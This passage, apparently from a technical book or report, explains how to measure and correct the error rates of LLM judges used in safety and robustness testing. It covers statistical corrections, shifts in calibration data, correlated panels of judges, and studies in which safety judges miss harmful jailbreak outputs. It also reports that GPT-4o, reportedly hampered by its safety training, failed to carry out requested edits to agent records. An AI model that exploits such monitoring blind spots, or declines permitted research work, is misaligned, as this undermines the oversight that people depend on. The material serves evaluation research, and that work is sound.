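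*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found high agreement between GPT-4o-mini and people, who gave the same verdict on 186 (93%) of 200 answers to harmful requests from three benchmarks. The judge had called 100 answers unsafe and people called 112 unsafe, so the judge must have missed 13 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged one safe answer.

The same model did far worse on answers selected for their difficulty. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examines a safety judge that gives each answer a probability of being harmful and passes uncertain cases to a second judge. The researchers had people label 200 answers and tried several models as the second judge, with these results:

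| Second judge | Answers | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | First judge uncertain | not reported | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | First judge uncertain | 1 of 9 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | First judge confident but wrong | 10 of 10 | not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | First judge confident but wrong | 9 of 10 | not applicable |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe answers in the first study and 58% of those in the uncertain group here. The prompts also differed, but a gap this large shows that a tester can learn little from a judge's accuracy figure without knowing which outputs it was measured on. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), jailbreak studies commonly validate their judges separately, on different datasets and under different conditions, which makes their figures hard to compare.

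### Failures that judges miss

Newer models help with the uncertain cases in the table, but hardly at all with the confident mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 also found only one of those ten harmful answers, the same one that GPT-5.6 Sol found. Ten cases are very few, and some of the labels may be wrong, because the two annotators disagreed about 29 of the 200 answers and the final label in those cases followed one of them. If the labels are right, though, a tester who switched to a better judge or added a second one would still miss most such failures.

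Missed failures can also be much more common than this, especially with small judges. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight judges sorted answers to jailbreak attacks into refusals, evasive answers, compliant answers and gibberish. Two of the sets of answers came from Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, with 900 answers in each. The table shows how many answers some of the judges called compliant. The last row is an estimate from human labels on a sample of about 100 answers per set.

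| Judge | Qwen answers | Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| People | 27.1% | 28.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B found no compliant answers in the Gemma set, so a tester who relied on it would have reported that no attack succeeded. Yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of those answers. The reference judge called 71.6% of them refusals, so a judge that called every answer a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often.

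Llama 3.1 8B labelled most of the answers it missed as evasive. The instructions described evasive answers partly by surface features such as disclaimers, and Bin Safi suggests that the small judges relied on these features instead of the content. This explanation fits the pattern, but Bin Safi did not test it by changing the instructions.

Even the larger judges found fewer compliant answers than people did. The human estimates are rough, with margins of about 11 and 15 points, and the people used slightly different categories, but the difference was in the same direction in both sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the opposite, with judges reporting too much harm. The two results are compatible because people in that study saw only flagged outputs, which can include false alarms but not the failures that the flagging judge missed.

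A simple count of how often each judge used each label would have exposed the small judges. Bin Safi recommends publishing these counts, because anyone who sees 180 answers labelled evasive and none labelled compliant should look at the evasive ones. The shop could do the same with its rubric. If the judge has checked 500 answers and never reported a missing receipt, the staff should read some of those answers before trusting it.

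A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Some answers responded to a harmful request with its opposite, such as explaining how to protect card data when the user had asked how to steal it. Classifying these as evasive rather than as refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points. All the decisions that Bin Safi made after the first round of labelling raised it by 16.3 points, from 42.3% to 58.7%, with no change in the answers or the judge. The share of compliant answers barely moved, so a tester who counted only those would have missed the change.

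Developers can reduce missed failures if they accept more false alarms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a panel of judges tuned this way. The panel missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which was the best balance among the panels its developers tried. If these rates held for every system, a system that gave hazardous answers in 5% of cases would have a reported rate of 40%, and one that gave them in 10% of cases would have a reported rate of 42%.

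The developers therefore warn against reading the rates as precise estimates. They grade each system by comparing it with a fixed reference system under the same judges. This cancels errors that affect both systems equally, but not errors that depend on the attack or the system's style. The developers also found that trained human annotators had more difficulty with answers to attacks than with ordinary answers, so the outputs themselves are part of the problem.

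### Differences between kinds of harm

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy also varied with the subject of the request. A model can therefore look more robust on one subject than another only because the judge recognises that kind of harm less often. Dev and colleagues tested judges with their Judge Reliability Harness, on benchmarks including HarmBench, and found none that was reliable in every setting.

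*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' verdicts on obvious and subtler harms. GPT-4o-mini answered 56 questions about violence, crime and similar subjects, and 300 subtler ones that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. Six judges then answered yes or no to questions about each reply, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. The table shows how often pairs of judges gave the same verdict on the English replies, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but works for any number of raters.

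| Question to the judges | Violence: same verdict | Violence: alpha | Advice: same verdict | Advice: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply a refusal? | 95.5% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Is the reply safe? | 92.0% | 0.60 | 73.8% | −0.04 |

The judges agreed fairly well about violence, but their agreement on whether advice was safe was no better than chance. The low alpha for refusals in the advice group is less worrying, because that group had almost no refusals.

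Most of the disagreement about safety may come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Six judges form 15 pairs, five of which include Claude Haiku 4.5. If the other five judges had called every reply safe and Claude Haiku 4.5 had called 79% of them unsafe, pairs would have agreed 73.7% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. If this explanation is right, the judges mostly differ about what "safe" means, and clearer instructions would help more than a better model.

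The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right, but it can show when a judge's verdicts are inconsistent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on English replies and their Hindi translations. In one case, the judge labelled the Hindi version unsafe because it had no warnings, but labelled the English original safe although it had none either. In general, this judge was better at detecting what a reply contained than what was missing.

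This weakness matters to the shop because the failure it worries about most is an omission. "Yes, within 30 days" contains no false statement, so the judge has to notice that the answer doesn't mention the receipt. The shop should therefore check its judge on answers with omissions separately from answers with false statements such as "60 days".

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does part of this check. It reports how often its automatic judge raised false alarms and missed successful attacks on 600 human-labelled outputs, separately for each kind of harm and each model tested. The shop could do the same for each kind of perturbation by labelling answers to misspelt, reworded and translated questions. Some of those answers should come from pairs that the judge passed, because if the shop labelled only the reported failures, it could count the false alarms but not the failures the judge had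 missed.

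## Correcting a measured failure rate for the judge's errors

The failure rate a judge reports includes false alarms and leaves out the failures the judge missed. A tester who knows how common each error is can correct the rate with simple arithmetic, without finding out which verdicts were wrong. But the judge's error rates are estimates, so the corrected rate is often too uncertain to show whether it is above or below a 5% threshold.

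### The correction formula

Let *t* be the true failure rate and *p* the rate that the judge reports. As in the discussion of balanced accuracy,

*p* = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain *t* turns this into

*p* = *t* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

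The numerator subtracts the false alarms the judge would raise if every pair were acceptable. The denominator is Youden's *J*. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Suppose the shop's judge fails 40 of 500 answer pairs, or 8%, and the threshold is 5%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.75, or 4%, so the assistant passes, although it would fail on the raw rate. A 4% rate means 20 real failures. The judge catches 16 of them and wrongly fails 24 of the other 480 pairs, which gives the 40 it reported.

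The result depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 0.70, the corrected rate would be 4.6%, and the assistant would still pass. But if the specificity on answers to misspelt questions were 0.90, the formula would give −2.9%, an impossible failure rate. Such a judge would raise about 50 false alarms even if all 500 pairs were acceptable, so its 40 reports are no evidence of any real failure. A negative result can come from chance or from an incorrect value for the specificity.

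The shop has to estimate the judge's specificity from a calibration set, the cases its staff have labelled. If the judge raised 5 false alarms on 100 acceptable cases, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from 0.888 to 0.978. The corrected failure rate is negative at the lower end, which the shop would record as 0, and 7.5% at the upper end. The assistant could be nearly flawless or well over the threshold, so the shop can't reach a verdict.

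### A confidence interval for the corrected rate

That range still leaves out two sources of error, the estimate of sensitivity and the chance variation in the 500 verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes all three. They count a correct answer as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" corresponds to the shop's specificity and the other way round. In the shop's terms, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

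[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*f* + (1 − *t*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*g* ] / *J*²,

where *se* and *sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of pairs in the test, *f* the number of labelled failures and *g* the number of labelled acceptable pairs. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side, with small adjustments that make it more reliable when samples are small.

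If the shop's staff label 100 failures and 100 acceptable pairs, the interval runs from 0 to about 10%. About three quarters of the variance comes from estimating the specificity and less than 1% from estimating the sensitivity, because *t*² is tiny when failures are rare. The 100 labelled failures help the shop choose a judge but do little to make a low corrected rate more precise.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten cases of each kind, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two kinds. For the shop's judge, their rule gives about six acceptable pairs for every failure. With 200 labels in total, this split reduces the margin of error from about 6.3 points to 5.3.

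In a test of the interval on Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and a random 10% of the pairs formed the calibration set. Across 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, which may be narrow enough to tell a strong chatbot from a weak one but is too wide to check a failure rate against a 5% threshold.

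The method assumes the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as in the test. It doesn't require the same failure rate in both, so the shop can add failures to its calibration set without biasing the result.

### Testing the rate against a threshold

A shop that only wants a pass or a fail can use a hypothesis test instead. It starts from the assumption that the assistant fails at least 5% of pairs, and abandons that assumption only if the judge reports so few failures that it becomes implausible. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapted this kind of test to imperfect judges. It needs the same data as the interval, plus the threshold and the risk of a wrong pass that the shop is willing to accept, such as 5%. With 100 labelled cases of each kind, the steps are:

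1. Calculate what the judge would report, on average, for an assistant exactly at the threshold. This is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.75%.
2. Subtract a margin for chance in the 500 verdicts and in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The margin is 4.0 points, which leaves 4.7%.
3. Pass the assistant only if the judge reports a lower rate than that.

The judge reported a failure rate of 8%, above the 4.7% limit, so the assistant doesn't pass. This result isn't evidence that the assistant is fragile, because the test limits only the risk of passing a bad assistant. Even an assistant that never failed would get a reported rate of 5% on average from false alarms alone, so it would exceed the limit more than half the time.

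Feng, Shen and colleagues prove that their method controls wrong passes up to error terms that disappear only as the samples grow, which is a little weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when the calibration set is extremely small or failures are rare, and rare failures are normal in a robustness test. They also warn that using the same labels to choose a judge and then calibrate it raises the risk of a wrong pass.

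Their most useful result for the shop is a condition for when the judge is worth using at all. With large samples, the test is better at recognising good systems than a test on the human labels alone only if

*J*² > [ *a*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*t* + (1 − *a*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/(1 − *t*) ] / [ *t*(1 − *t*) ],

where *a* is the threshold. If the shop's true failure rate is 4%, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 1.42. The shop would do better to ignore the judge and test the assistant on a random sample that its staff have labelled. With the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity above about 98.5% to be worth using in this way.

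Experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers agreed with the theory. Every method kept wrong passes at about 5%, and the judge-based test beat using human labels alone when the judge was good. No practical method did as well as a hypothetical test given the judge's exact error rates. This difference, which the researchers call the "Oracle Gap", comes from having to estimate those rates from a small number of labels.

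### Prediction-powered inference

The shop can also use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which estimates only the judge's average error and doesn't require its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the staff label 200 randomly chosen pairs in addition to the 500 that only the judge has rated. In these 200 pairs the judge flags 16 failures (8%) and the staff find 8 (4%), so the judge's rate is 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from the 8% that the judge marked as failures in the other 500 pairs gives an estimated failure rate of 4%.

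In general, the estimate is

*t* = (judge's rate on the unlabelled pairs) − (judge's rate on the labelled pairs − staff's rate on the labelled pairs).

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula. But it can still be worse than ignoring the judge, since a poor judge adds more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

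*t* = (staff's rate on the labelled pairs) + *λ* × (judge's rate on the unlabelled pairs − judge's rate on the labelled pairs).

With *λ* = 0 the judge's verdicts have no effect on the estimate, and with *λ* = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the staff's, and is about 0.28 for the shop's judge. The table shows each method's approximate 95% margin of error, calculated from the published variance formulas for the same 200 labels and 500 further verdicts.

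| Method | Margin around the estimate of 4% |
|---|---|
| Staff labels alone, without the judge | ±2.7 points |
| Correction formula | ±5.3 points |
| PPI | ±4.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±2.4 points |

The judge's 500 verdicts narrow the margin of error by at most 0.3 points, and two of the three methods that use them give a wider margin than the staff labels alone. None of the margins is small enough for an estimate of 4% to show that the true failure rate is below 5%.

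PPI requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the test pairs, so a calibration set with extra failures biases its estimate. If half of the labelled pairs were failures, the shop's judge would underestimate their failure rate by 7.5 points. PPI would then add 7.5 points to the 8% and estimate a failure rate of 15.5%. The correction formula would still give 4%, because it uses separate error rates for failures and acceptable pairs.

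In a practical trial in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled user sessions as successes or failures with about 82% accuracy. PPI saved about 70% of the true labels but needed 8,943 sessions to bring an upper bound down to 10%, compared with 3,045 when every label was correct. This is a good trade for the shop, which can produce misspelt questions with a short program, but not for a tester who has to wait for real customers.

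### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

When human labels are scarce, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible and distort the corrected failure rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this distortion by restricting each error rate to a set range. It uses constrained maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed counts of human labels and judge verdicts most probable within those ranges.

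By default, the ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the labels. Given the data and a neutral starting assumption, each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value. For the shop's judge, with 5 false alarms in 100 acceptable pairs, the specificity would have to lie between about 0.91 and 0.97. More labels narrow the range.

Unlike PPI, the method accepts a small bias in exchange for less random variation. If the ranges exclude the true error rates, collecting more verdicts from the judge won't remove the bias. When failures are rare, mistakes about the false-alarm rate matter most. At a failure rate of 4%, a small error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate from Shen and colleagues' formula 24 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

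On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group lowered it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. Because mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, a 30% reduction makes a typical error only about 16% smaller, for example 2.0 points instead of 2.4. The theory covers only fixed values for the error rates, not ranges that come from the same labels as the estimate.

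### How many human labels a judge can save

The small gain from PPI++ in the shop's example reflects a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed only so far, however many verdicts it gives.

They consider a tester who has a random sample of human labels and any number of the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts, and who wants an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The judge can then make each human label worth at most

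1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels. PPI++ with the best weight reaches this limit when the judge's verdicts are unlimited, so no cleverer unbiased method can do better. For the shop's judge, *ρ*² is 0.29 and the limit is 1.42. To estimate a failure rate of 4% to within 1 point, the shop would need about 1,475 labels without the judge and still about 1,040 with it.

The main theorem replaces the correlation *ρ* with a condition that is easier to check. If the judge agrees with people in at least 50% of cases, but its agreement rate is no higher than the system's pass rate, then *ρ*² is at most 0.5 and the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

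Robustness tests easily meet this condition. The shop's assistant passes in 96% of cases, while its judge agrees with the staff on 94.4%, so the limit applies. A judge that passed every pair would agree with the staff on 96%, and a real judge must exceed that figure to reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels either. A judge that fails 4% of the shop's pairs at random would give the right failure rate on average and agree with the staff on 92% of pairs. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with theirs, so it couldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

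In practice the savings are usually smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for several judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The limit stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also report that the gain in earlier studies of PPI was rarely above 50% and never reached 100%.

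There are several ways around the limit:

- **The judge is more reliable than the system.** This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than writing it, or when the system is weak. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to eight. At a failure rate of 4%, that means disagreeing with people on only 1% of pairs. A yes-or-no question about the receipt might achieve this, but a broad question about quality probably wouldn't.
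- **The judge gives probabilities.** A judge that is 55% sure of a failure provides more information than a bare "fail". On MMLU this raised the savings, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.
- **The tester chooses which cases people label.** The theorem assumes a simple random sample. Dividing the cases into groups first can help, although in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely saved more than half of the labels compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups.
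- **The tester accepts some bias**, as the method with bounds on the judge's error rates does.
- **The tester already knows the judge's error rates.** A shop that tests its assistant every week could reuse one calibration set for months, so that each new test needs hardly any labels.

The 70% saving with GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't clearly contradict the theorem. The theorem is about the variance of an estimate from a given number of labels, whereas that test kept collecting sessions until an upper bound was low enough.

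If the shop has to collect several hundred labels anyway, it should choose carefully which cases to label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends having people rate more cases of the types where the judge's ratings predict theirs poorly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises testers to start by using the judge's scores to organise a simple human sample, and to add a statistical correction only if it improves the result enough to justify its full cost. The plain correction formula nearly doubled the shop's margin of error, which supports this advice.

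### When the calibration set differs from the test set

Reusing an old calibration set is the most tempting way around the limit and also the riskiest, because every method above assumes that the labelled cases resemble those that only the judge has rated. The correction formula and the hypothesis test require the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. PPI requires the judge's average error to be the same, which usually means the failure rate must be the same too.

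Judges' error rates change with the style of the answers and under attack, so labels on answers to clean questions may be a poor guide to a judge's error rates on answers to misspelt ones. None of the margins of error accounts for this. If the shop measured a specificity of 0.95 on 10,000 answers to clean questions, its interval would be very narrow but still wrong if the specificity on answers to misspelt questions were 0.90.

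Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when testers use one calibration set for two systems. Suppose the shop's assistant and a rival both fail 4% of pairs, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the shop's assistant and 0.92 for the rival. The judge's reported failure rates are then 8% and 10.9%. If the shop corrects both figures with a specificity of 0.95, it gets 4% for its own assistant and 7.8% for the rival. The correction removes most of the false alarms but widens the gap between two equally good assistants from 2.9 points to 3.8, because it divides the gap by *J*.

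This problem gets worse as *J* shrinks, because the correction divides by *J*. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing a calibration set produced a confident result that favoured the wrong model. In a simulation where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, with a confidence interval, before trusting any corrected comparison. This requires labels for each system, which reduces the saving.

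*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two groups of results using 48 labelled cases for each. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so either group could have done better. The paper points out that labelling more cases would narrow this interval, but would not justify assuming that the scorer makes the same errors on the labelled cases as on the rest.

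A tester can check the assumption only with labels from the test itself. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examined 448 cases, across eight judges and eight subject areas, in which a correction for a judge's confidence scores was moved from one area to another. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two areas did not reliably predict whether the correction would still work. The judge's error on a small labelled sample from the new area was a better predictor. The shop therefore needs to label a fresh random sample whenever it changes the assistant, the judge's prompt or the kind of perturbation, and check whether the old specificity still holds. Suppose the judge wrongly failed 5 of 100 acceptable answers to clean questions, and then 10 of 100 acceptable answers to misspelt ones. The difference could be chance, but the shop can no longer rely on the corrected rate of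 4%.

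## The regress: who checks the judge

Every correction for a judge's errors starts from labels that somebody has to supply, and those labels may be wrong too. This leads to a more general objection to using judges in robustness tests:

1. The shop's assistant is a neural network that nobody has verified, meaning that nobody has proved it behaves correctly on every input. The shop therefore needs an oracle to decide whether its answers pass.
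2. The oracle is the judge, another neural network that nobody has verified.
3. The shop therefore has to test the judge, and that test needs its own oracle to decide whether the judge's verdicts are right.
4. If this new oracle is also a model, the shop has to test it as well, and so on without end.

The regress argument could support the weak conclusion that a robustness verdict is only as good as the evidence that the judge is reliable. It could also support a stronger conclusion, that no judge's verdict can ever be justified because the checking never ends.

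An oracle's verdicts can be useful evidence before anyone has verified the oracle, even though they aren't conclusive, so the strong conclusion does not follow. Suppose the assistant fails 4% of answer pairs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. A pass from the judge lowers the chance that a pair is a real failure from 4% to 0.9%, and a fail raises it to 40%.

The regress also wrongly assumes that each check is as doubtful as the one before it. The shop's manager can see at a glance that "Yes, within 30 days" doesn't mention the receipt, so checking this verdict is much easier than building a reliable assistant. The weak conclusion still holds, because the 0.9% and the 40% are wrong if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are wrong. The practical questions are where the shop stops checking and how much doubt is left at that point.

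### Human labels on a sample

Most testers end the regress by checking the judge against labels that staff assign to a sample. This assumes that the staff label correctly, that the sample resembles the rest of the test, and that the requirement doesn't change while they work.

When failures are rare, even a few labelling mistakes matter. Suppose 20 of 500 pairs are real failures, and the staff mislabel a random 2% of pairs. They will mark about 29 pairs as failures, a rate of 5.8%, so the assistant misses the 5% threshold even though its true failure rate is 4%. The judge's sensitivity will also appear to be 55% instead of 80%, because the judge correctly passes most of the pairs that the staff wrongly failed.

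This takes little work to fix. If two colleagues reread the 29 pairs and the majority decides each label, nearly all the wrong labels will be corrected, provided that people make mistakes independently. The doubt shrinks along this chain, which is the opposite of what the strong conclusion requires.

A changing requirement is harder to deal with. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria, writes checks for them (short programs or prompts for a judge) and keeps the checks that best match the user's own grades. In the standard task, a model had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets.

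The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. Two at first failed every output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. For the hashtag "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to drop only the hash sign. EvalGen gave both a program that looked for the hash sign, but its results matched only the second participant's grades.

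Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before seeing the outputs. The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes. The researchers doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, but they didn't test this.

A robustness test is prone to criteria drift because perturbations produce unusual answers. The shop's rubric may not cover an answer like "Did you mean a lamp? If so, yes, within 30 days with the receipt." Once the staff decide whether a clarifying question is acceptable, their earlier labels may no longer match the requirement. The shop should let them revise the rubric on a pilot batch, settle the wording, and then label a fresh sample. The rubric, like the threshold, has to be final before they see the results of the real test.

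Labelling a sample also leaves the other verdicts unchecked. Shankar and colleagues point out that fully aligning a judge with its user would require labelling every output, which would make the judge unnecessary. A few labels may not even be enough to choose good checks. Using 16 graded outputs for each of two tasks, EvalGen chose checks that caught 73% of bad product descriptions but also rejected 39% of good ones. On summaries of medical conversations, its checks caught only 33% of bad outputs and rejected 10% of good ones.

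### Panels of judges

Another proposal is to have several judges check each other. It draws on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more often than wrong and that they make their mistakes independently. But language models learn from similar data in similar ways, so their mistakes may not be independent.

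The effective number of votes measures how much independence is left. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*).

Nine judges count as nine votes if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. Adding judges cannot raise the effective number of votes above 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. On the first set, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5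 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Even unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they looked. On the first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and about 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also agreed on verdicts that people rejected.

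Newer and stronger judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench 2:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
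| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If three judges were each 92% accurate and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual figure was 93.3%, so the two extra judges added little. Using models from different companies didn't help either, since their errors were about as strongly correlated as those of the three Gemini models.

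Although their mistakes are highly correlated, strong judges are wrong together less often than weak ones because they make far fewer mistakes. From the figures in the table, two of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with 16% for two of the small open models. The effective number of votes therefore measures how much the extra judges add, not how accurate the panel is. The mixed panel had the most effective votes but was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges. It was the most accurate panel on a set of safety comparisons, where the strong judges had less of an advantage.

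Repeated runs of one judge are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations on one benchmark of 0.94 to 0.97 between runs of Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 between runs of MiniMax judges. At these correlations, five runs are worth about 1.0 to 1.4 independent votes. A formula that assumed independent errors mispredicted the juries' accuracy on this benchmark by about 8 points, while one that included the correlation was off by less than 1 point. Going from one run to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this is weaker evidence of correlation, because a majority vote can't be expected to help a judge that is usually wrong.

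A judge may also make the same mistakes as the assistant. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

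For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model got 51%. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, and they warn that this could weaken panels of judges. Their evidence is a correlation from multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't establish why the models err alike.

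A panel therefore doesn't end the regress, because it is one more judge whose error rates the shop has to measure against human labels. The staff can use the panel's disagreements to choose which pairs to read, but they should also read some unanimous pairs. The shop must also not count three verdicts on each of 500 pairs as 1,500 independent results. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, this kind of counting produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once.

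### Tests that models write and check

The shop could instead test its judge on artificial cases with known labels. But if a model writes those cases, somebody has to check that the labels are right. In the Judge Reliability Harness, Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write most of the edited answers and Gemini 3 Pro to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. When Gemini 3 Pro raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini took over the checking, so the same model wrote and approved the case.

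Human reviewers then accepted the edited answers from three benchmarks without changes. But they had to correct 14 of the 16 AI agent records that GPT-4o was supposed to alter so that the agent's behaviour broke the rules. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the model's safety training. Without the review, a judge that rightly passed a harmless record might have lost a point for missing a violation. GPT-4o was also one of the judges under test, so it could have overlooked the same problems in both roles.

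A simple program can sometimes avoid this problem. If it deletes "with the receipt" from an acceptable answer, the shop's requirement determines the correct verdict, so no model is needed to decide it. But neither these edits nor label-free consistency checks show how often the judge misses the failures that real typos cause, so the shop still needs human labels on answers from the test itself.

### A guarantee about measured bias

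Mathematical guarantees seem to offer a firmer way to end the regress. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a method that limits how far a judge's scores can move when an irrelevant feature of an answer changes, but its theorem guarantees much less than the title suggests.

Let *D* be a fixed batch of answers, such as the shop's 500, and *f*(*D*) the list of scores that the judge gives them. A program picks an answer at random and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as its layout, which produces a new batch *D*′. The judge's sensitivity to this change (not to be confused with the share of failures it detects) is

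Δ = √(average of ‖*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D*′)‖²),

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list of differences, treated as a vector. If the change moves one score by 1 point in 4% of draws and otherwise does nothing, Δ is √0.04, or 0.2.

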